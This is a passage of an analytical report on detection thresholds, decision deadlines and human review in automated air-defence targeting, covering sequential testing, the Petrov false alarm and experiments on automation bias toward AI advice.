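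Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, raises the upper bound to 9,900 but adds only between four and five looks, on average, for a real threat. This reduction may well be necessary where harmless objects vastly outnumber threats. The test can also run much longer than average. For about one threat in twenty, it would continue past the 29 looks of the fixed-length version, and a defender cannot know in advance which threats those will be.

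### Looks that share an error

*Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (2022) points out that the formulas for the average number of looks assume that looks are independent and come from the same distribution. An approaching aircraft violates both assumptions. Later looks are usually sharper than early ones, as they were for the drone detector of Reuter and colleagues, so the sum may stay near zero at long range and then move quickly. This change in sharpness mainly affects when a decision is reached. Dependence between looks is more serious because it makes the error rates themselves unreliable.

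A friendly fighter flying straight at a radar with a dead transponder looks threatening on the first look for reasons that still hold on the tenth. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling can be remarkably low. In the simplest case, every pair of looks has the same correlation r, and n looks are worth

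n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent looks. With r at 0.2, the 29 looks of the fixed-length test are worth 4.4, and an endless series would be worth only 5. Statisticians call this figure the effective sample size. *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* likewise finds that the information in correlated measurements can stay bounded however many there are.

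Software that wrongly assumes independence will keep adding up the same error and reach a bound despite this ceiling. If Wald's test uses the bounds above but every pair of looks has a correlation of 0.2, it labels about 12 per cent of harmless objects "threat", instead of 0.1 per cent. The running ratio is still 990 when the test assigns the label, so nothing on the display would distinguish these cases from correctly labelled ones.

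### Why a deadline draws the bounds together

Unlike decisions in air defence, Wald's test has no time limit. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu (2007) added a deadline to the problem and a small penalty for each moment of delay. They proved that the range of probabilities in which waiting is worthwhile can only shrink as time passes, with the upper bound falling and the lower bound rising until they meet.

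This is because another look is valuable only if it might change the decision. With thirty looks left, a defender can gain from waiting, since later looks may still show that an object judged 80 per cent likely to be a threat is harmless. With one look left, that judgement is too unlikely to be reversed to justify the delay. The proof also covers cases where the defender knows only how probable each possible deadline is, for example because the object's speed is uncertain. It assumes that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. Frazier and Yu note that the range for waiting may widen over time if this assumption is false.

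At the last useful launch time, only the cost-based rule from the previous section applies. In the worked example, it required a likelihood ratio of 200. Early on, with bounds at 990 and 1/100, a system would keep watching both an object with a ratio of 300 and one with a ratio of 100. At the deadline, it should fire at the first and let the second pass, even though the evidence about each is unchanged.

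Wald's saving matters only if the defender has a use for the spare seconds, such as a second shot, a human check or the next track. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a hard deadline with no reward for finishing before it. For normally distributed measurements, the best test is then the same as the fixed-length test. It never declares a threat before the deadline, because later measurements could always reverse early evidence of one.

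In planned strikes against fixed targets, nothing outside the attacking force has to bring the bounds closer together. But a daily quota of targets creates a deadline, and the theory predicts that analysts working to it will accept weaker evidence near the end of the day.

### How many seconds are left

The first section's calculation of the last useful launch, with the system's own reaction time subtracted, gives the time left for a decision:

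decision time = (detection range − minimum interception range) / threat speed − minimum interception range / interceptor speed − reaction time

Suppose a radar detects a missile at 25 kilometres, which is about as far as an antenna 15 metres above the sea can detect an object skimming the waves. The defender must intercept the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and the system needs 10 seconds to process the track and launch. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 66.7 seconds to cover the 20 kilometres to the interception point. Subtracting the interceptor's 5.6-second flight and the 10 seconds of reaction time leaves about 51 seconds for human verification. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers the same distance in 20 seconds, which leaves about 4 seconds.

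| Assumptions | 300 m/s missile | 1,000 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 51 s | 4 s |
| Detection at 50 km | 134 s | 29 s |
| Interception as close as 3 km | 60 s | 9 s |
| Reaction time of 5 s | 56 s | 9 s |

Saving five seconds in processing makes little difference against the slow missile but doubles the decision time against the fast one. Doubling the detection range helps far more in both cases. Against a low-flying target, however, the horizon limits that range, so the defender would need to mount the radar higher or on an aircraft. A more powerful radar in the same place would not help.

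If the radar supplies one independent look a second with a d′ of 1, 51 seconds are enough for the fixed-length test, and Wald's test usually finishes with more than half a minute left. A fast missile allows only four looks, which combine into a d′ of 2. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.1 per cent, a system would catch about 14 per cent of fast missiles. To catch 99 per cent, it would have to accept false alarms on about 63 per cent of harmless objects also judged on four looks. No threshold avoids this trade-off, so a defence against fast missiles needs a better sensor or information received before the missile arrives.

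The 51-second limit also depends on one shot being enough. To leave time for a second shot after a five-second check of the first (shoot-look-shoot), a crew has to make its first decision within about 37 seconds. Against the fast missile, this sequence is impossible even if the crew decides instantly.

Human review takes up part of the same time budget. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) timed volunteers who used a written decision tree to classify simulated radar tracks. The volunteers took an average of between 9 and 15 seconds per track. The fast missile leaves less time than even a proposed five-second minimum for human review. The slow one leaves time for a person to review about four tracks, so if ten appear together, someone or something must choose which four the person will see.

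### Two thresholds and a band between them

A system with a single threshold treats an object just above the threshold the same as one far above it. With two thresholds, the software decides the clear cases at both ends and refers the band between them to a person. Muric and Minton analyse this arrangement for a reviewer with limited capacity. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the reviewer is perfect, reviewing an object with threat probability p prevents, on average, p or 1 − p errors, whichever is smaller. This is 0.5 errors at a probability of 50 per cent and 0.05 at 5 per cent. The reviewer should therefore start with the cases nearest 50 per cent, and widening the band adds cases where a review prevents fewer errors on average.

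When a miss and a false alarm have unequal costs, the band of cases to send to a person moves away from 50 per cent. The value of a perfect review is the smaller of the two expected costs, p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP, and it is largest where they are equal, at the cost-based threshold. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is about 5 per cent. An object with a 4 per cent chance of being a threat should then go to a person before one with a 50 per cent chance, because at 50 per cent the software's decision to fire already has a fairly low expected cost. Centring the band on 50 per cent would therefore send people many of the wrong cases.

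Muric and Minton's reviewer never makes a mistake, so more review can waste effort but never add errors. Kaza and colleagues drop that assumption. Their operator makes some mistakes even when unhurried, and more as the number of referred cases, w, rises. For each object they calculate a referral index, which is the machine's expected cost minus the person's:

referral index = min[12p, 8(1 − p)] − [8(1 − p) × F(w) + 12p × (1 − H(w))]

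Here 8 is the loss from a false alarm and 12 the loss from a miss, the values Kaza and colleagues used in their trial. F(w) and H(w) are the person's false-alarm rate and hit rate when w cases arrive together. The first bracket is the loss from the machine's better option, and the second is the average loss from the person's decision. A positive index means that referral reduces the expected loss.

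An operator who followed the decision tree perfectly would catch 87 per cent of hostile objects and raise false alarms on 4.6 per cent of the others. For an object with a 0.45 probability of being hostile, the expected loss is 5.4 if the machine calls it harmless and 4.4 if it calls it hostile, so the machine would call it hostile. The operator's expected loss is 0.9, with 0.2 from false alarms and 0.7 from misses. The index is the difference between 4.4 and 0.9, which is 3.5, a strong reason to refer the case to the operator.

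For a clear case with p at 0.02, the machine calls the object harmless, with an expected loss of 0.24. The person's expected loss is 0.39, because even a careful operator sometimes calls a harmless object hostile, and nearly all objects at this probability are harmless. The index is −0.15, so referral would slightly increase the expected loss even if the operator had nothing else to do. On these figures, referral reduces the expected loss when p is between about 0.03 and 0.83, as long as the operator has time to do the work properly.

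The best number of referrals depends on the whole batch. For each possible workload, the software calculates every object's index at that workload, picks the highest ones and adds them up. It then chooses the workload with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the expected cost under their assumptions, and they tested it on people in an experiment described in the next section. In simulations with 25 sets of assumptions, the rule's cost was at least 15 per cent lower than that of referring a preset number of objects at random. Referring a preset number chosen by index did almost as well, which is useful for a commander who wants a steady workload for the crew.

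### How sending everything to a person can add errors

A simple model of a busy operator reproduced fairly well the performance that Kaza and colleagues measured. In the model, the operator takes 12 seconds per case and so finishes ten in two minutes. The system then labels any remaining cases at random, marking half of them as hostile. Their automatic classifier used a cruder decision tree, with a hit rate of 81 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 18 per cent, so the person is clearly better than the classifier on any single case.

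The table applies these figures to a batch of 30 objects that arrive within two minutes. Six of them are hostile, a share chosen here for illustration.

| Arrangement | Threats missed, of 6 | False alarms, of 24 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all 30 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 48 |
| Person gets 10 at random, machine decides 20 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 38 |
| Person gets all 30, random labels for the unfinished 20 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 94 |
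| Person gets all 30, unfinished 20 count as harmless | 4.3 | 0.4 | 54 |

Sending everything to the better classifier nearly doubles the number of errors, from 5.5 to 10.6, because two-thirds of the cases go unexamined. The experiment labelled those cases at random for convenience, but few weapon systems would work that way. The last row is closer to a weapon that fires only with approval, where a track that nobody reaches counts as harmless. This nearly eliminates false alarms but misses four of the six threats. In a weapon that fires unless someone objects, the machine's label stands for every track the person does not reach. If the person takes tracks in no particular order, the result matches the second row, even though all 30 tracks were nominally under human supervision.

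The choice between the last row and the second therefore depends partly on how heavily each type of error is weighted. With weights of 8 and 12, the approval system does worse than the unaided machine. If a false alarm were three times as bad as a miss, the approval system would do better than any other row.

The index also assumes that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's once the object's true nature is fixed, which may not hold in practice. Kaza and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people and software extract different features even from the same picture. But a person who reads the same speed, altitude and missing IFF reply from a display may also find the machine's hard cases hard. The person's average hit rate would then overstate how well people perform on the cases the rule sends them. A designer could check this by measuring operators' error rates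 on referred cases alone.

### Confirmation by a second sensor

Another way to verify an alarm is to require two sensors to agree. Suppose that each has a hit rate of 95 per cent and labels 1 per cent of harmless objects as threats. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel a harmless object only 0.01 per cent of the time. Requiring agreement also lowers the hit rate to about 90 per cent, because a threat missed by either sensor no longer raises an alarm. Accepting an alarm from either sensor would miss only 0.25 per cent of threats but produce nearly twice as many false alarms as a single sensor.

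Now suppose that half of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause that triggers both sensors. The joint false-alarm rate is then about 0.5 per cent, fifty times the rate if their errors were independent. A single sensor's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95. Agreement between two independent sensors would raise it to about 9,000, but the shared cause limits it to about 180, below the 200 required in the previous section's example. Two sensors of the same make, or two displays fed by one radar, may be close to this case. The value of waiting for a second sensor therefore depends more on whether its errors have different causes than on its own accuracy.

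On 26 September 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, had to report whether the attack was real. He judged it a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, in a rare alignment with their orbits.

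The later launch reports added little evidence, since the same reflected sunlight could have caused all of them. Petrov recalled that the message had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously quickly. No number of checks on the same satellite data could reveal that the data were misleading. Ground radar could, because it transmits its own signal and is not affected by reflected sunlight. It had still detected no missiles after several minutes.

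This check was possible because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Ground radar cannot detect such a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection means little in the first minutes and becomes evidence against an attack only later. Petrov also had reasons to doubt the alarm that did not come from any sensor. The system was new, and it reported only five missiles, while he had been told to expect a massive American first strike. Even so, he said in 2013 that he had never felt certain of the decision. He could not launch anything himself, and scholars still disagree about whether a report of a real attack would have led to retaliation. Engineers later corrected the fault by cross-referencing a satellite in a different orbit.

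### Gaining time or information without destroying the object

When the threat estimate falls between the two thresholds, the crew can keep watching the aircraft, but it can also repeat the IFF query, call the aircraft by radio or ask a fighter pilot to look at it. Each of these checks is worth the time only if at least one possible result would change the decision.

Repeating an IFF query helps if the first one failed for a passing reason, such as a wing briefly blocking the antenna. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of friendly aircraft have broken transponders, that the rest answer nine queries in ten, and that enemies never answer. One silence is then 3.6 times as probable from an enemy as from a friend. A second silence raises the ratio to 4.8, but further silences cannot raise it above 5, because a broken transponder stays broken. By the fifth query, the crew learns almost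 nothing more. The second query is still worthwhile because it gets an answer from 90 per cent of the friendly aircraft that have working transponders but missed the first.

A radio warning tests how an aircraft behaves. If, for example, 60 per cent of harmless aircraft turn away within 20 seconds of a warning, compared with 5 per cent of attackers, turning away divides the likelihood ratio of attacker to harmless aircraft by 12, while flying on multiplies it by only 2.4. Flying on is weaker evidence because many harmless pilots are on another frequency or do not realise that the warning is for them. If the ratio is 100 before the warning and the crew needs 200 to fire, the aircraft's response determines whether they fire, since the ratio becomes either about 240 or about 8. If the ratio is 20, the crew will hold fire after either response, and the warning can only contribute to a later decision.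 In the time budget above, a 20-second warning fits easily into 51 seconds but not into 4.

A crew also has to decide how long to wait for an answer. In *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) model a decision-maker who can abandon a query but then learns nothing from it. They find that a time limit on each query does not change the expected total cost if the cost becomes known only after the answer arrives. A crew, however, can see the seconds passing while it waits, so it can stop listening once a reply is so unlikely that another kind of check would be a better use of the next second.

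Some of a warship's defensive measures, such as releasing decoys or jamming a missile's seeker, do little harm if the object turns out to be friendly. Since the required likelihood ratio is proportional to the harm a false alarm does, the threshold for using these measures should be much lower than for firing an interceptor. If releasing decoys in response to an airliner were a thousandth as bad as shooting it down, and decoys worked as well as an interceptor, the required ratio in the earlier example would drop from 200 to 0.2. Decoys that work less often would need a higher ratio, but the crew could still use them long before it had enough evidence to shoot.

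If the crew can abort an interceptor in flight, it can keep deciding after launch. Against the 1,000-metre-per-second missile, the interceptor flies for 5.6 seconds. Being able to abort until one second before impact increases the crew's total decision time from about 4 seconds to 9. This uses up an interceptor and reverses the default of semi-automatic mode, because after launch the interceptor will destroy the object unless the crew aborts within a few seconds. The extra time is most valuable when a reply or a second sensor's reading is already on its way, because a crew that keeps watching the same radar track may only see the original error repeated.

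## Experiments with people checking an automated classification

The referral rule in the previous section requires knowing how often human operators catch threats and how often they raise false alarms when time is short. Researchers have measured both rates. They have also studied whether people still judge for themselves after seeing the machine's answer, which the rule does not take into account. If people only repeat the machine's label, their agreement adds no evidence, however long they take.

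### Running out of time

Kaza and colleagues recruited adults through public advertisements and paid them 25 Canadian dollars each to work at a simulated radar screen. Clicking a dot showed the object's speed, altitude, origin, identification response and other details, which the participant checked against the written decision tree. Each round lasted two minutes and contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. After three practice rounds, participants played 24 more and could rest between rounds.

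Human accuracy fell as the rounds contained more objects. The simple model from the previous section, in which a person finishes ten objects and the computer labels the rest at random, came within 10 percentage points of the measured rates. The table compares the model's rates with those of the machine's cruder decision tree. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a "hostile" label, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

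| Who labels, and how many objects in two minutes | Hostile objects caught | Harmless objects mislabelled | Likelihood ratio of "hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, up to 10 | 87% | 4.6% | 19 |
| Person, 12 | 81% | 12% | 6.6 |
| Person, 15 | 75% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Machine, any number | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |

With 15 objects, a "hostile" label from the person's station is weaker evidence than one from the cruder machine. In the model, the whole decline comes from objects the person never reached. Participants probably also made some mistakes on the objects they did reach, since a margin of 10 points is wide compared with a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent.

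The measured rates may also overstate how well operators perform. Kaza and colleagues discarded the results of ten of the 28 people in this trial, who had completed less than 55 per cent of their objects, and kept the other 18. If those ten were slow rather than uninterested, a group with no one excluded would do worse under a heavy workload.

A second trial, with 14 valid participants out of 15, tested which objects the computer should refer. Kaza and colleagues prepared 12 batches of 30 objects and ran each batch under two policies. The computer referred seven objects chosen at random under the first policy, while under the second it chose objects by the referral index and rarely referred more than nine. The total number of referred objects was similar, at 84 under the random policy and between 70 and 100 under the index policy, so any gain came mainly from the choice of objects.

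Choosing by the index lowered the cost of errors (t = 25.61). With 14 participants, this means the average reduction was nearly seven times the standard deviation of the reductions across participants. The result is therefore very consistent, but a t-statistic does not show how large the reduction was as a share of the total cost. Some of the consistency came from the design, because in most rounds the machine labelled at least 21 of the 30 objects identically for every participant.

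### Following wrong advice

Kaza's participants never saw the machine's label, so they could not defer to it. Operators of real systems usually do, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a common measure of this bias, the number of cases in which a person gives up a correct initial answer after wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

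In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, each partly hidden, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of this description.

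Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the five easier rounds, where participants could still work out the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of their AI trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

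Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the advice was right in only about half of the trials, and a rate of 45 per cent would mean that people rejected nearly all of the correct advice. The counts make more sense if they include participants who already had the right answer and kept it after the advice agreed.

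The next table uses the same counts to roughly estimate the value of the check. It assumes that half of the AI advice was right and that participants' first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds. In those practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options.

| | Cadets | Public |
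|---|---|---|
| Correct AI labels that the person would end up accepting, of 100 | 88 | 62 |
| Wrong AI labels that the person would end up accepting, of 100 | 31 | 66 |
| Likelihood ratio of the person's agreement | 2.8 | about 1 |

On these figures, the cadets would reject about two-thirds of the wrong labels, but also 12 per cent of the correct ones. Of the 31 wrong labels they would accept, 23 would match a mistake they had already made and only 8 would result from following the advice. Their own skill at recognising aircraft therefore mattered more than their resistance to the machine's advice. Agreement from the public would give no information about whether a label was correct, so a battery that waited for it would lose time without reducing its errors.

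The cadets do seem to have done better than the public, but the experiment cannot show that training was the reason. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the combined sample neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also mostly men, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

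### Random advice and uncertain memories

People deferred to the machine far more often in the two experiments that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The first involved 135 students in a laboratory and the second 423 American adults online. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

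The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. When it agreed, they kept their answer in about 98 per cent of cases. In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

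UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounds this to a fall from about 70 to about 50 per cent and does not mention that the lower figure covers only the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, the robot agreed and people almost never changed their answers. If first answers were equally accurate in both halves, accuracy over all trials fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

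In the first experiment, participants who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with, at about 49 on a scale of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who believes that a partner sees better has good reason to defer in a doubtful case, so calling this blind obedience would go too far. The belief was wrong, since the robot was guessing, but participants had little chance to find this out because nobody told them whether their answers had been correct.

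The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a box that displayed text. They were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" on the robot's advice than the reverse. If crews behave similarly, they will follow wrong advice to hold fire more readily than wrong advice to fire. A human check could therefore stop some false alarms but still miss real threats wrongly labelled "friendly".

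### Why the results differ

Nobody appears to have repeated Holbrook's experiment directly, but two research teams have since reported contrary results from military participants. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 Australian officer cadets in the role of a gunner covering a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds showing an unknown person with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera. The cadets could click the mouse to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

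Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by the same team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), limits this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. There may also be a small effect that the experiment missed, because 81 people made only 12 decisions each, and these 972 decisions were spread over several combinations of clothing, objects and labels. A label such as "vehicle" is also weaker advice than a recommendation to shoot.

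The second team used a close replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) covers two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

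This study has the largest of the military samples and is probably the closest to real targeting work. But it mainly compares sources of information, and a person who approves fewer AI-recommended strikes may be rejecting good and bad recommendations alike. To learn whether the check improved decisions, researchers would also need to compare approvals of correct and incorrect recommendations. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations and asks for more research on the conditions that increase or reduce reliance.

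One such condition seems to be the quality of the person's own evidence. The Australian cadets had a clear video and ignored the labels. In the easier rounds at West Point, participants had a partly hidden aircraft and a guide to its features, and a minority followed wrong advice. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second, and most deferred. The studies differ in too many other respects to prove this explanation, but Holbrook's finding that less confident people deferred more often supports it. If it is correct, it is a problem for air defence, where a crew often has nothing to look at except the display that produced the label.

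Participants' knowledge and motivation may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and the bias was much weaker where experts worked on realistic tasks.

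It also matters whether people make their own judgement before seeing the advice. Kahn and Holbrook both asked for an answer before giving any advice. Participants in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* also judged first, and they were considerably sceptical of contradictory AI advice. An air-defence display normally shows the label from the start, so a crew has no earlier opinion of its own to defend. The West Point figures could therefore understate how often people would follow a wrong label in practice. Asking a crew to classify a track before revealing the label might keep the two judgements more independent, but it would take seconds that the crew may not have when facing a fast missile.

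Time pressure has no settled effect on trust in the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one experiment in which it made people rely on the machine more and another in which they relied on it less when time was critical. Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine even with unlimited time to think. Kahn and colleagues combined short time limits with hidden features, so their main comparison does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Kaza's trial gives the firmest result on time, and the main damage in that trial came from objects that nobody examined.

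### Frequent false alarms and frequent misses

A crew's willingness to check also depends on how the system has performed in the past. Research on this goes back to simpler warning devices, and it often combined two habits that the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer separated. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and misses should mainly weaken reliance.

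In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which a quarter, half or three-quarters were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, so when only a quarter were genuine, they ignored about three-quarters of the alarms.

This habit, known as probability matching, would be harmful in the worked example with 4,000 friendly objects for each hostile one. With a d′ of 3 and the best threshold, each alarm had about a 15 per cent chance of being real, which was enough to justify firing. A crew that matched probabilities would respond to only 15 per cent of alarms, and so on average to fewer than one of the four real threats that the system caught. The defence would fail even though the designers had chosen the correct threshold, because the crew had in effect added a second one.

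Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested reliance and compliance together in 2007. Thirty-two students tracked a target while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Some had an aid that tended to miss failures, and others had one that tended to raise false alarms. As the theory predicted, misses reduced only reliance, and students with the miss-prone aid spent more time checking the raw display. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did, probably because every false alarm interrupts the operator and draws attention to the aid's error, whereas a miss can pass unnoticed.

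That result is a practical reason, beyond the direct harm of false alarms, not to set a very low threshold. It does not show that designers should always prefer misses, because missing a gauge reading in a student experiment does little harm, while missing a missile may kill the crew before any loss of trust in the system could matter.

In 2003 Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar loss of trust in an early study of target recognition. They showed students photographs of terrain, some with a camouflaged soldier, together with the output of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, trust and reliance recovered, even when they were unwarranted.

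Too few errors can cause the opposite problem, in which people trust the system too much. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system mislabels 10 harmless aircraft in a thousand and a wary crew catches 6 of those mistakes. An improved system mislabels only 2, but its trusting crew catches just 10 per cent of the mistakes. The number that slip through falls from 4 to 1.8, so the improvement is still worth having, but safety now depends almost entirely on the software. Anyone who assumed that the crew would still catch 60 per cent would expect only 0.8 to slip through, less than half the true figure.

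Experimenters often describe an aid by a single percentage of correct answers. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time, because Wickens and Dixon had earlier put the level above which people tend to rely on automation at about 70 per cent. For air defence, this percentage is nearly useless without the rates of false alarms and missed threats. Where friendly objects outnumber threats 4,000 to 1, a device that never raises an alarm is right 99.98 per cent of the time but misses every threat.

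### Showing people how reliable the machine is

If people trust an aid too much or too little, an obvious remedy is to tell them how reliable it is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tried this in 2009 with a simulated combat-identification aid for soldiers. The aid queried a transponder, much as IFF does, and showed one light for "friend" and another for "unknown". Participants who were told how reliable the "unknown" light was adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. This information is easy to provide, but it is the same for every target.

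A display can also show an updated confidence estimate for each case. McGuirl and Sarter tested such a display in 2006 with 30 flying instructors in a moving flight simulator. A decision aid diagnosed whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, which require different responses from the pilot. Half of the instructors knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence. Over 28 approaches each, the instructors who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

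The instructors had professional skills, limited time and advice that was sometimes wrong, so this experiment is closer to a weapon crew's situation than most of the student experiments are. But the instructors could also feel how the aircraft responded, and they could use the updated confidence to decide when to treat a poor response as a sign that the aid was wrong. A battery crew that fires at a misidentified aircraft cannot correct the mistake unless it can abort the interceptor.

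Confidence displays do not always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on each mission, with advice from an automated aid that was right three times in four. Seeing how the aid reached its recommendation made their choices more accurate, but seeing its confidence did not. An explanation can give a person something specific to check, such as an assumption about fuel, while a confidence level only suggests how much to rely on the aid.

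Explanations also have limits. In a similar vehicle task, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, and that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI agents that gave more explainable recommendations, but that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

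More information may also raise trust without improving judgement. In the Israeli experiments, extra detail raised approval of AI-recommended strikes to the level for human intelligence, and the abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluation. Dzindolet's student participants became more willing to rely on the aid after an explanation, even when they should not have. A rise in approvals therefore doesn't show whether judgement improved or only trust did. A display improves judgement if people accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones.

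The cadets at West Point changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The public paid little attention to either description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the descriptions as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response would be useful in service if the descriptions were accurate. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, so the description could not help anyone identify more aircraft correctly.

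The same would happen with a poorly calibrated classifier. If it gives a friendly aircraft a high threat score, a crew that sensibly relies more on confident classifications will be more likely to fire.

### How far these experiments are from combat

Most participants in this research would never have to make such decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how far people rely on AI advice, found that most studies used novices and that about a third only simulated the AI. The cadets and the Israeli personnel are closer to real operators, but cadets lack the experience of an air-defence operator who has spent years on one console. That experience could make operators faster and more accurate, or it could get them used to accepting labels that have nearly always been right.

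Nobody in these experiments was in danger. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike, and the participants said they took the task seriously. But the researchers concede that the task was not especially stressful and did not resemble real military procedures. No ethical experiment can fully reproduce the fear of a crew that believes a missile is seconds away. The crew may die if it wrongly holds fire, which could make it more willing than any volunteer to accept a "missile" label.

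The advice was also wrong unusually often. Holbrook's robot gave random answers, and Kahn's advisers were wrong in about half of the trials. These designs produce many errors to study in a short time, but they are weak evidence of how people would treat a system that had been right for months.

Threats were also far more common in the experiments than in real operations. In Holbrook's trials, half of the symbols stood for enemies, whereas in Iraq in 2003 there was one hostile missile for every 4,000 friendly flights. In Kaza's trial, a "hostile" label had a likelihood ratio of 19 when it came from an unhurried person and 4.5 when it came from the machine. If their errors were independent, a "hostile" label from both would have a ratio of about 85. With 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile, about 98 per cent of the objects that both labelled hostile would still be harmless.

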